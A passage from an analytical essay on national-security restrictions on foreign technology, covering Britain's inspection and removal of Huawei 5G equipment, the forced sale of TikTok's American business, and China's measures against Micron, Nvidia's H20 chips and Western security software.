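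By mid-2018 engineers could rebuild one of four pilot products, a piece of broadband equipment, from source, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions they did not have. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, and Huawei had promised to extend this to all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted that the improvement would last, because Huawei was producing the matches as a special project rather than as a routine result of its build process.

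A match proves only that the inspectors read the right code. They may still have missed something in it, and their conclusions apply only to that version. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, and the centre had to analyse each separately.

### What the inspectors found

HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and weak cryptography. The inspectors also examined the software of a Huawei 4G base station. It contained 70 complete copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a free and widely used encryption library, and 304 partial copies of 14 versions. To repair a flaw in OpenSSL, an engineer would have had to find and fix every affected copy. A later release contained only six complete copies, but it still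 appeared vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

Huawei's programmers also broke the company's own rules, which required "safe" functions for copying data in memory. These functions check that the data fit into the space available. On one circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11% of direct calls to one family of copying functions went to unsafe versions. In some places the code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one. The NCSC thought that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

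In each report from 2018 to 2020, the board said it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks to national security were under control. Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering. The NCSC replied that Huawei had offered a budget but no plan. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment, and Huawei's repair added a command that switched off some of the product's defences, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. The following year's report found "no overall improvement" during 2020, according to the trade publication Capacity, although Huawei pointed to passages that credited it with considerable progress on third-party components.

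The NCSC stated in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. As far as it knew, nobody had exploited the 2019 vulnerabilities in Britain. These statements only partly clear Huawei, because an accidental flaw is as useful to an intelligence agency as a planted one, and whoever uses it can deny any intent. The inspectors also could not rule out a hidden addition in the many products whose builds they had not matched.

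The findings also do not show that Huawei's equipment was worse than its competitors'. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, published by the London think tank RUSI, noted that Britain had potentially been able to scrutinise Huawei more closely than any other supplier. The board's reports contain no comparable figures for Huawei's main rivals, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland.

### The 35% cap and the case for exclusion

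On 28 January 2020 the NCSC published advice on "high risk vendors", a category that included Huawei. Among its reasons for including the company, NCSC (2020) listed Huawei's large market share, the poor quality of its engineering, Chinese cyber attacks on Britain and the National Intelligence Law, under which China could order Huawei to harm British interests. Operators were to keep such vendors out of the network's core, which identifies users and directs their traffic. In the access network, which consists of the masts and base stations that phones connect to, each such vendor could supply at most 35% of 5G base stations, and its equipment could carry at most 35% of the traffic. Operators that exceeded these limits had three years to comply.

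The NCSC allowed Huawei a share because operators would otherwise depend on two suppliers, and a fault in one supplier's products could then disable much of the country's network. It told Parliament that the 35% figure was a judgement, not a scientific calculation, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020). One witness thought the figure was close to Huawei's existing market share. The NCSC also said that nobody could make the case for excluding Huawei completely on cyber security grounds alone.

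Australia had reached the opposite conclusion in August 2018. Without naming Huawei, its government told operators that they might fail to protect their 5G networks if they used suppliers that a foreign government could direct outside the law. In older networks the sensitive functions sat in a separate core, so a compromised base station could do only limited damage. 5G moves some of these functions closer to the user, because applications that need an almost instant response cannot wait for data to travel to a distant core. An attacker who controlled equipment at the edge could bypass the protections around the core. The government said it had found no combination of technical controls that reduced this risk enough.

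Other arguments support excluding Huawei. As with Kaspersky, no code review could rule out a later order from the supplier's government, and operators keep network equipment for years. In a conflict, China might care more about shutting masts down than about listening to calls, and a 35% cap would still leave a large part of the network exposed. The NCSC told the committee that a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security had already broken into suppliers that manage other firms' computer systems and, through them, gained control over the customers' networks.

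Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, replied that although 5G spreads the sensitive functions out, operators can still identify them and keep them separate. The NCSC added that attackers had broken into telecoms networks through poor network security, without planted flaws or help from a manufacturer. Banning Huawei would not stop such attacks. Senator Tom Cotton told the committee that American and Japanese experts sided with Australia. Levy's argument is a reasonable answer to the fear of spying on the core. It does less to answer the fear of sabotage, since even a base station with no sensitive functions can be switched off.

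### How an American trade rule changed the British advice

The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, five years before it added Kaspersky, citing criminal charges that Huawei had violated sanctions on Iran. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell Huawei certain American goods and technology. The listing initially had a limited effect on British networks. The NCSC explained in its analysis of the sanctions that the rules generally covered foreign-made products only if more than 25% of their content was American. Huawei had also stockpiled components and could replace others with chips that its subsidiary HiSilicon designed. The NCSC took the listing into account in January 2020 and still considered the risk manageable.

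On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department closed this gap. Factories anywhere in the world now needed an American licence to supply Huawei with chips of its own design if they made them with American technology, which nearly all advanced chip production used. The NCSC considered four ways in which Huawei might respond:

- It could break the American rules, which Huawei said it would not do.
- It could redesign its products around other companies' standard chips. The NCSC did not trust Huawei's engineers to do this safely, and Washington could easily extend the rule to cover those chips too.
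- It could make chips without American technology, a task that would normally take decades.
- It could wait for Washington to relent, which the NCSC thought unlikely.

Any new equipment would therefore contain unfamiliar parts, which Huawei would have developed in a hurry with untested tools. HCSEC had 39 people and could not have examined all of this. The centre was also on the Entity List, as part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so the new rule could have prevented Huawei from sending it designs and binaries to inspect.

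The NCSC withdrew its assurance for the redesigned 5G equipment on 14 July 2020. The same day, ministers announced that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, 2020). Since network operators are the main customers for this equipment, the decision amounted to a market ban. Parliament gave ministers the necessary powers in 2021, and in October 2022 the government issued binding orders that kept the 2027 deadline.

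The United States had changed which products Huawei could build, and therefore which products British inspectors could vouch for. The published British analysis does not mention any newly discovered spying or backdoor. *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, from the trade website Telecoms.com, found the British reasoning plausible but thought it implied that the earlier position had "flimsy foundations". The earlier position was at least openly conditional. The board had said that even its limited assurance depended on years of experience with the existing equipment, and that experience would have been much less useful for products with new chips.

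The NCSC's reasoning supports the ban on new purchases better than it supports the order to remove old equipment. Its revised advice still covered Huawei's existing 5G equipment, and the NCSC concluded that replacing everything quickly would be more dangerous than keeping it. A seven-year deadline avoids that danger. The technical reasons for setting any deadline were less direct. Spare parts might run out, and further sanctions might stop Huawei from maintaining its products.

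The NCSC also treated broadband differently. It was willing to keep trying to manage the risk of redesigned Huawei fibre equipment for a transitional period, because Nokia was the only other sizeable supplier and the NCSC judged that depending on a single company would be worse.

The House of Commons Defence Committee accepted the technical explanation, but thought ministers should have started removing Huawei before the sanctions in order to protect Britain's alliances. After the January decision, 42 American lawmakers had written to Parliament to urge a reversal. The MPs also said they had "clear evidence of collusion" between Huawei and the Chinese Communist Party apparatus, and pointed to the company's ownership and subsidies. Fortune (2020) noted that Western officials had until then called Huawei vulnerable to pressure from Beijing, without accusing it of actively colluding. MyJoyOnline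 reported that the committee did not explain the exact nature of the ties. Huawei called the committee's report "opinion rather than fact".

### Trade, costs and replacements

President Trump openly connected the security dispute with trade. In May 2019, a week after the Entity List decision, he called Huawei very dangerous while saying that it might be included in a trade deal with China. His offer made it harder for allies to treat American warnings as purely technical, since he seemed willing to relax the restrictions without any change in Huawei's products. A government can still bargain over a danger it believes is real. In July 2020 he claimed credit for the British ban.

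Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, estimated in Parliament that the January restrictions had already delayed 5G by a year and cost up to £1 billion. He expected the purchase ban to add another year and up to £500 million, and the removal of old equipment to cost hundreds of millions more. In total, he expected a delay of two to three years and costs of up to £2 billion (House of Commons, *UK Telecommunications*, 2020). Outsiders could not check these figures because, as his fellow minister Warman (2020) told an MP, the government's modelling contained commercially sensitive information.

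The companies' cost estimates varied with their interests. Vodafone, which used Huawei equipment, had warned that a delay of 18 to 24 months could cost the British economy between £4.5 billion and £6.8 billion. Ericsson, which stood to win the replacement orders, reportedly disputed the high estimates. BT expected the £500 million it had already set aside for the 35% cap to cover the full ban as well.

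Ericsson and Nokia were the only other major suppliers of British mobile access networks, and BT had already chosen Ericsson for its new mobile core. In fibre broadband, BT's network division Openreach had recently added the American company ADTRAN as a supplier. Britain had no large manufacturer of its own to protect, so industrial policy is a weak explanation for the British decision. It better explains the American decision, because the chip rule did worldwide damage to Huawei, China's leading technology company, regardless of its sales in Britain.

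Excluding Huawei also left Britain at risk of relying on too few suppliers. The NCSC had warned that the national mobile networks would be less secure and less resilient if they all depended on only two. In November 2020 the government published a plan to attract more suppliers, but a parliamentary committee found that it came too late to prevent the problem, according to SCL's *UK’s reliance on two vendors poses risks to 5G network resilience*.

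### The European Union's rules

In January 2020 the European Union's member states and the European Commission agreed on a "5G toolbox" of non-binding recommendations. The toolbox advised governments to assess how far a foreign state could interfere with each supplier and to restrict high-risk suppliers in the sensitive parts of their networks, and advised operators to use more than one supplier. Governments applied it unevenly. In June 2023 the Commission said that ten member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers, and that Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers. Germany waited until July 2024 to agree with its operators that they would remove Chinese components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026.

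On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would make these recommendations mandatory. Once a list of high-risk suppliers was published, mobile operators would have 36 months to remove key components from those suppliers. Similar restrictions could apply in other critical sectors, such as energy. The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

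Huawei objected that the EU should judge suppliers by evidence and technical standards, not by country of origin. The British reports make that argument awkward for Huawei, which did badly by technical standards too. But the company has a point about who would benefit, because Ericsson and Nokia are both based in the EU. The Commission, unlike the British government, would be protecting its own manufacturers as well as its networks.

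## TikTok and the forced change of ownership

The US government let TikTok stay in the country if its Chinese owner sold it, an option it did not give Kaspersky or Huawei. TikTok is a short-video app with more than 170 million users in the United States. Its owner, the Beijing company ByteDance, acquired the video app musical.ly in 2017, along with 80 million monthly American users, and used that audience to launch TikTok (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In April 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell the American business or lose access to the market. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly American owners took over part of that business, but ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture and still owns the algorithm that picks the videos.

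### What officials feared and what they could show

One of American officials' two fears was that China could obtain the data TikTok collects. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) quotes a House report on the data the app reportedly gathered, including users' ages, phone numbers, precise locations, contacts and private messages. If a user shares a contact list, TikTok can also read names, photos, job titles and notes about people who have never used the app. Officials worried that Chinese intelligence could use this data to track federal employees, blackmail people or spy on companies.

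There was good public evidence that ByteDance employees in China could access American users' data. In June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported on leaked recordings of internal meetings in which staff described such access in late 2021 and early 2022. Hetzner (2022) noted that this appeared to contradict a TikTok executive's sworn testimony to the Senate that a security team in the United States oversaw the data. Two former employees later told Fortune (2024) that staff had routinely shared American users' data on internal systems open to colleagues in China, for testing and troubleshooting.

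The most damaging evidence came from ByteDance itself, which admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained the IP addresses and other data of two journalists who had reported on it. The employees were trying to find the source of leaks by checking whether the reporters had been in the same places as ByteDance staff. ByteDance dismissed four people, two of them in China. The episode shows that employees could use the app's data against particular people and that internal controls did not stop them, but not that the Chinese state requested or received any of the data.

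The other fear was that China could covertly steer what Americans see. TikTok's algorithm chooses videos for each user based on their past behaviour, so a small change in its settings could make a topic more or less common in millions of feeds without anyone noticing. The public evidence for this fear was thinner. In 2019 the Guardian published internal moderation rules requiring staff to suppress videos about Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence, but ByteDance said it had already retired them. In court, the US government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. Outsiders could hardly settle the question by comparing TikTok with other apps, since a topic may be rarer on TikTok simply because its users are younger or live in different places.

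### Project Texas

ByteDance negotiated with the U.S. government throughout 2021 and 2022 over an agreement that would let it keep TikTok. Its plan, called Project Texas, relied on Oracle, a software and cloud company based in Texas. Oracle would store American users' data on its own servers and control access to the data. It would also inspect the source code, compile the app from it and send the app to the app stores. A separate American subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would manage the data under directors approved by the government. Officials could order a temporary shutdown if the company broke the agreement. TikTok began to carry out parts of the plan without waiting for a signed agreement.

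On paper, the plan for Oracle to build the TikTok app itself was stricter than the British inspection of Huawei. The British centre had struggled for years to prove that Huawei's products came from the code it had read.

The government still judged the plan insufficient. It told the courts that ByteDance had refused to stop collecting American data or to stop sending it to China to train the algorithm. It also doubted that anyone could monitor what passed between ByteDance and its American subsidiary. A Justice Department official put the code at two billion lines and cited an estimate from Oracle that a review would take three years, according to a letter by the Democratic senator Markey (2026). That works out at about 1.8 million lines a day:

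2,000,000,000 lines / (3 × 365 days) ≈ 1.8 million lines a day.

ByteDance would meanwhile have kept changing the code. The official added that even a complete review could not establish that the platform's features would serve only commercial ends. This objection is stronger than the one about the code's size, because the same lines of code can promote cooking videos or suppress videos about Xinjiang, depending on a setting. It is weaker for stored data, since Oracle could have logged who opened the files on its servers.

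### The sale-or-ban law

Earlier attempts to act without Congress had failed. In August 2020 President Trump used emergency powers to ban dealings with TikTok, but federal courts blocked the bans because they exceeded those powers. He also ordered ByteDance to sell, and the Biden administration suspended the court case over that order while it negotiated with the company. In December 2022 Congress barred the app from federal devices, a measure similar to the first step against Kaspersky.

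The House then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act by 352 votes to 65 in March 2024, and the Senate passed it by 79 to 18 on 23 April. The Act forbids companies to distribute, maintain or update a "foreign adversary controlled application". This puts the burden on app stores and hosting firms, and users are not punished. The Act names ByteDance and TikTok. It covers other large apps controlled by a foreign adversary only if the president finds that they pose a significant threat to national security.

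TikTok had 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to complete a "qualified divestiture". The president decides whether a sale qualifies, and must make two findings:

- A foreign adversary no longer controls the app. Under the Act, a company in which investors from an adversary country own 20% or more counts as controlled.
- The sale rules out any operational relationship between the American business and its former affiliates under adversary control, including cooperation on a recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

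The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. *TikTok on the Clock*, an article in the University of Miami's law review, notes that scholars found the approach unusually aggressive because Congress itself ordered the sale, whereas security reviews of foreign owners traditionally end in agreements to reduce the risk.

### Why the Supreme Court relied on data collection

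TikTok and a group of its users argued that the Act violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Supreme Court upheld the Act on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline, and no justice dissented.

The two alleged harms led to different legal tests. A law that restricts speech because of its content must survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That test arguably applies to the goal of stopping China from steering the videos. Preventing China from collecting personal data does not concern content, so the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, an easier test that asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Court also found that Congress would have passed the Act to protect personal data alone, so it did not decide whether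 the fear of manipulation could justify a ban.

TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collects, but argued that China was "unlikely" to demand the data because Beijing has better ways to obtain such information. The Court answered that it owed substantial deference to Congress's predictions about security. Given the record of China's long effort to build datasets on Americans, the Court found it reasonable to infer that China might use ByteDance to get the data, even if it had never done so. The users also pointed out that other apps collect as much. The justices replied that Congress need not solve a whole problem at once, and stressed that a law against any other company would need its own examination.

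The government had also filed classified evidence that it withheld from TikTok's lawyers. The Court stated in a footnote that it had decided the case on the public record alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, welcomed that choice. He warned that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns", because a party normally has the right to see and rebut the evidence against it. He suggested that Congress might look for a way to handle classified material fairly. He also praised his colleagues for not endorsing the argument about manipulation, writing that what one person considers "covert content manipulation" another considers "editorial discretion".

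The ruling is therefore better evidence about the law than about whether TikTok was dangerous. Working on an unusually short schedule, the Court checked that Congress had reasonable grounds for concern and made no finding that China had misused the app. But it based its decision on evidence that TikTok could see and answer.

### A year without enforcement

TikTok went offline in the United States as the deadline arrived, but Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) notes that it returned before many users noticed. It was absent from American app stores for 26 days. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump suspended enforcement for 75 days. He suspended enforcement again on 4 April, 19 June and 16 September, according to the House Republican Policy Committee. A fifth order, on 25 September, moved the deadline to 23 January 2026, according to Chain Store Age. The joint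 venture closed on 22 January 2026, 368 days after the original deadline. Markey, who had opposed the Act, called the delays illegal.

The delays left TikTok running for a year, which suggests that the government did not expect China to exploit the app soon. In August 2025 the White House opened its own TikTok account, although the app was still barred from federal devices. Trump also said he might lower tariffs on China in return for approval of a sale, much as he had once offered to include Huawei in a trade deal.

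But a risk can be real without being urgent. If the harm comes from data piling up over many years, one more year adds little to what ByteDance already had. The White House could also reasonably prefer a slow sale to a quick ban that would take away an app millions of people liked. The delays undermine the claim that the country could not wait, which was the reason for the short deadline and the hurried court case. They do less to weaken the case for a change of owner.

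### Who owns and runs the new TikTok

The new company is called TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX hold 15% each, for a combined 45% according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance holds 19.9%, just below the Act's limit of 20%. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third, and smaller investors, including the family office of the computer maker Michael Dell, hold the rest.

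The venture has the final decision on moderation and on trust and safety policy, according to its announcement, which Silver Lake published. But the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that advertising, marketing and e-commerce stay with other TikTok companies that belong to ByteDance. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* reports that some American employees learned they would work for one of these companies rather than the venture.

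| Part of the American business | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| User data | The joint venture, on Oracle's servers |
| Moderation and safety policy | The joint venture |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owns it; the joint venture licenses a copy and retrains it |
| Advertising, marketing and e-commerce | Companies that belong to ByteDance |

ByteDance may have had little freedom to sell the algorithm. In August 2020, weeks after Trump's first order, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, so selling the algorithm required Beijing's approval as well as Washington's. A government can use such export controls to veto a forced sale, but not an ordinary ban.

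Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, wrote that the result looked much like the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. As in that plan, Oracle guards the data and inspects the code. The main difference is that ByteDance no longer controls the company responsible for protecting the data.

### Whether the sale removed the risks

Under Project Texas, ByteDance owned the American subsidiary, so a Chinese order for data would have gone to the subsidiary's owner. ByteDance now lacks the votes to change the venture's security rules, and the venture says ByteDance employees may not directly access or retrieve data from Oracle's protected servers. The remaining gap is the advertising business, which usually needs some information about the people who see the advertisements. In May 2026, Markey asked the venture what user data flows back to ByteDance,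 how often and by what route.

The sale did much less about the algorithm. Retraining it on American data replaces the patterns it learned from earlier users, but not necessarily the code ByteDance wrote around them, such as rules for filtering videos before ranking. Markey asked which parts the venture would retrain and when. He also warned that ByteDance could hide a harmful change in an urgent security update, so that the venture would have to either install it without reviewing it or leave users exposed during a long review. This could happen only if ByteDance still supplies updates, and the licence is not public.

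The licence also raises a legal problem, because the Act forbids "any cooperation" over a recommendation algorithm. Markey considers the licence exactly the kind of tie that Congress meant to end. In *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, Trump (2025) determined that the sale qualified, a decision the Act leaves to the president. According to Legis1, the administration argues that the venture operates the algorithm and that trusted American security partners monitor it. Officials called this kind of monitoring unworkable when ByteDance offered it in 2022, though it may be an adequate safeguard.

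The government then relaxed its own ban. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded on 16 July that federal employees could use the new version of TikTok on official phones. The 2022 law covers apps from any entity "owned by ByteDance Limited", and the Justice Department's lawyers read "owned" as requiring a controlling stake. They relied on a letter from the joint venture's general counsel for the facts about data security and cited no outside audit. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridiculed their reading of "owned". PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026) reported that by 11 August the White House had ended the federal device ban and said that American ownership had removed the threat.

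Chinese state media took this as an admission. China Daily's *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026) quoted experts who said the restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics. This criticism of the Act fails, because Congress had openly made ownership the test, and changing the owner is a sensible remedy when the risk is that a government could compel the owner. It is a fairer criticism of the deal, which changed the shareholders more than it changed the software.

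### India's ban and the rivals who gained

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology banned TikTok outright, along with 58 other Chinese apps, on 29 June 2020, two weeks after 20 Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops. The ministry cited India's sovereignty and security and complaints about data sent abroad, but published no technical findings. It made the bans permanent in January 2021. TikTok lost a market of about 200 million users. In spring 2020, the analytics firm Sensor Tower had estimated that India accounted for about 30% of the app's downloads worldwide.

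The Indian company ShareChat launched Moj, a replacement for TikTok, within days, and two other Indian apps, Josh and MX TakaTak, also attracted millions of users. American companies soon followed. Instagram began testing its short-video feature, Reels, in India in July 2020, and YouTube chose India for the first trial of Shorts in September. Reels and Shorts went on to lead the market, while ShareChat's parent company took over MX TakaTak in 2022 as the Indian apps consolidated.

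The ban explains only part of the American companies' growth in India. Instagram released Reels in more than 50 countries that August, including many where TikTok stayed legal, so it would probably have gained Indian users anyway. Still, the Indian government was promoting self-reliance, and its ban, which was aimed at China, gave much of the market to Meta and Google. Those companies were also TikTok's main rivals in the United States and stood to gain most from a ban there. The forced sale instead kept TikTok competing with them and benefited Oracle and the other investors, who bought into an established platform whose owner had to sell.

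## China's measures against American chips and security software

American companies gained customers when India banned Chinese apps, but they have lost customers in China through similar government measures. Since 2023 Chinese authorities have barred important buyers from purchasing Micron's memory chips, questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in its AI chips, and reportedly told companies to replace American and Israeli security software. The authorities published no technical findings in any of these cases.

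### The Micron review

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data security, and its Cybersecurity Review Office examines technology that might endanger national security. On 31 March 2023, the CAC announced a review of the products that Micron, a memory chip maker from Idaho, sold in China. DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project, translated the one-sentence notice and lists the review's legal basis as the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Cybersecurity Review Measures, which set out the procedure for such reviews.

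The Measures require operators of "critical information infrastructure" to request a review before they buy a network product that may affect national security. Each review is supposed to cover one product in one use, so the same device could be approved for a factory but rejected for the electricity grid. The Micron review, however, covered a whole supplier, and DigiChina could not tell what had triggered it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), ministries in the review system can also propose a review themselves if they see a threat.

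The CAC had already used these powers flexibly against a Chinese company. In July 2021 it opened a review of the ride-hailing firm DiDi two days after DiDi listed in New York. It added foreign listings to the written grounds for a review only after opening this one. In July 2022 it fined DiDi about $1.2 billion.

Micron failed its review on 21 May 2023. The CAC said the products had "serious network security risks" and told infrastructure operators to stop buying them, but it did not specify the risks or the products, according to Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*. Outsiders therefore had no specific claim to test. The US Commerce Department replied that the claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023).

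The order went further than a procurement ban, because China's definition of critical infrastructure can include telecoms, transport and finance as well as public bodies. Makers of phones and laptops could still buy from Micron. But Beijing had not specified exactly which companies counted as critical, and Geopolitechs notes that even companies outside the definition became very cautious about Micron.

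The review may not have depended on a flaw in the chips. Article 10 of the Measures lists supply disruption "due to political, diplomatic, and trade factors" as a risk, so a product can fail a review because Washington might stop its sale. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, linked the Micron case to the shock that repeated changes in American export rules had caused. China had good reason to worry about depending on American suppliers. The United States had restricted exports of chipmaking technology to China and had moved to stop Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese competitor of Micron, from buying certain American components.

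Washington could stop any American chip maker from selling to China, so dependence does not explain why the CAC chose Micron. Washington could also block sales of South Korean chips made with American technology, as it had done with the chips that Asian factories made for Huawei. Chinese media offered another explanation, accusing Micron of lobbying for the American restrictions. The timing also looked political, because the CAC announced its decision during a G7 summit in Japan, days after Micron had said it would invest up to 500 billion yen ($3.7 billion) there. Micron was an easy target for retaliation, because Chinese buyers could get similar chips from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea.

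Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected little damage to Micron, since most of its Chinese customers made consumer electronics, but its server business did not recover. Reuters' *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025) reported in October that the company planned to stop supplying data centres in China but keep selling to car and phone makers. It had missed a boom in which Chinese investment in computing data centres rose ninefold in a year, to 24.7 billion yuan. Samsung and SK Hynix benefited, as did the Chinese companies YMTC and CXMT, which were expanding with government support. Mainland China's share of Micron's revenue fell from 14% in 2023 to 7.1% in 2025, according to Chinese media reports that Chinascope summarised. Part of that fall reflects Micron's fast-growing AI sales elsewhere.

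### Nvidia's H20 and the American location bills

Nvidia designed the H20 AI chip for Chinese customers, limiting its computing power to meet American export controls. The Trump administration effectively banned its sale in 2025 and reversed the decision that summer. On 31 July, soon after the reversal, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip (Fortune, 2025). A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the CAC did not open a formal review like the one Micron faced.

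In a short statement translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC said serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It did not describe them. It cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking features, and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips be equipped with location verification before export. It would also have required the department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. In the House, Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, wanted to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker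 targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The White House's AI Action Plan, published about a week before the summons, also recommended exploring location checks.

The proposed location check relies on the speed of light. A secure server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. The chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, provided nobody else can forge it. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has had time to go at most 1,500 km each way:

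distance ≤ (300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds) / 2 = 1,500 km.

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that this would show roughly which country a chip was in. Such a check does not read the customer's data or turn the chip off. Foster's second idea is much closer to the shut-off function the CAC feared, and he acknowledged that it would be harder to build.

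These proposals gave China a reason to worry about future chips, but they were weak evidence about the H20, because Congress had not passed either bill and Nvidia had no legal duty to add anything. However, Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Cotton's bill also allowed location checks in software or firmware, the low-level code that controls a device, so a manufacturer might be able to add one without redesigning the chip.

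Nvidia denied the accusations. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that the company's chips should never contain a kill switch, because hackers could take control of it. The post cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the NSA introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Cotton's bill addressed a similar danger by requiring officials to examine whether each additional mechanism could create new vulnerabilities.

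Nvidia had also claimed publicly that it could not track its products after selling them. In November 2026 Foster said that company representatives had told him privately that they could implement the tracking rules, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed an interview in MIT Technology Review. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. If he is right, the feature is feasible, but that would not show that Nvidia had secretly installed it.

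By then the bill had changed. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including on-site inspections (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). In November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the act as requiring them. Cotton's original bill had no such clause, so the clause could not have reassured the CAC in July 2025.

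### The push for Chinese AI chips

While the CAC was questioning Nvidia, other Chinese officials sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Gulf Times' *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips after Trump resumes sales* (2025), a Bloomberg report. In some notices, they asked why a company preferred the H20 to Chinese chips and whether it had found security problems in Nvidia's hardware. The second question suggests officials were still looking for evidence of such problems. Shares in Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, rose by the daily limit of 20% on the news.

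Chinese officials had urged companies to buy domestic chips since at least 2024, well before the backdoor allegation. They gained another reason when two members of Trump's cabinet, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, publicly called the H20 outdated and said that selling it could limit Huawei's growth in China. Chinese officials could therefore object to the chip even if it was secure.

In November 2025 Beijing went beyond the H20 and told new data centres that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Data centres less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. The rule excluded AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia, so it did not depend on a fault in any particular product.

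The policy was expensive for Chinese AI companies. Huawei was struggling to make enough advanced chips, and Biden administration officials had estimated that losing the H20 would make running advanced models three to six times as expensive for Chinese companies. Beijing nevertheless applied the same caution to the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip that Washington agreed to license in January 2026. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

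Letting in limited numbers of the chips makes more sense as a way to manage dependence than as a response to a known backdoor. If officials had found a hidden shut-off function, they would have had little reason to let the country's biggest internet companies install thousands of them. They might still accept a suspected risk in commercial data centres that they would not accept in a ministry.

### The instruction on security software

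In January 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli suppliers. The suppliers included Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Broadcom's VMware from the United States and Check Point from Israel, according to Aaj News' *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026), a Reuters report. Fox Business' *China bans dozen US and Israeli cybersecurity firms over national security concerns* also named CrowdStrike. Officials were concerned that the products could collect confidential data and send it abroad.

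Reuters, which relied on people who knew of the notice, could not establish how many companies had received it. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported in The Edge Singapore that companies had to identify the listed suppliers' products on their systems and replace them with domestic technology by the first half of 2026.

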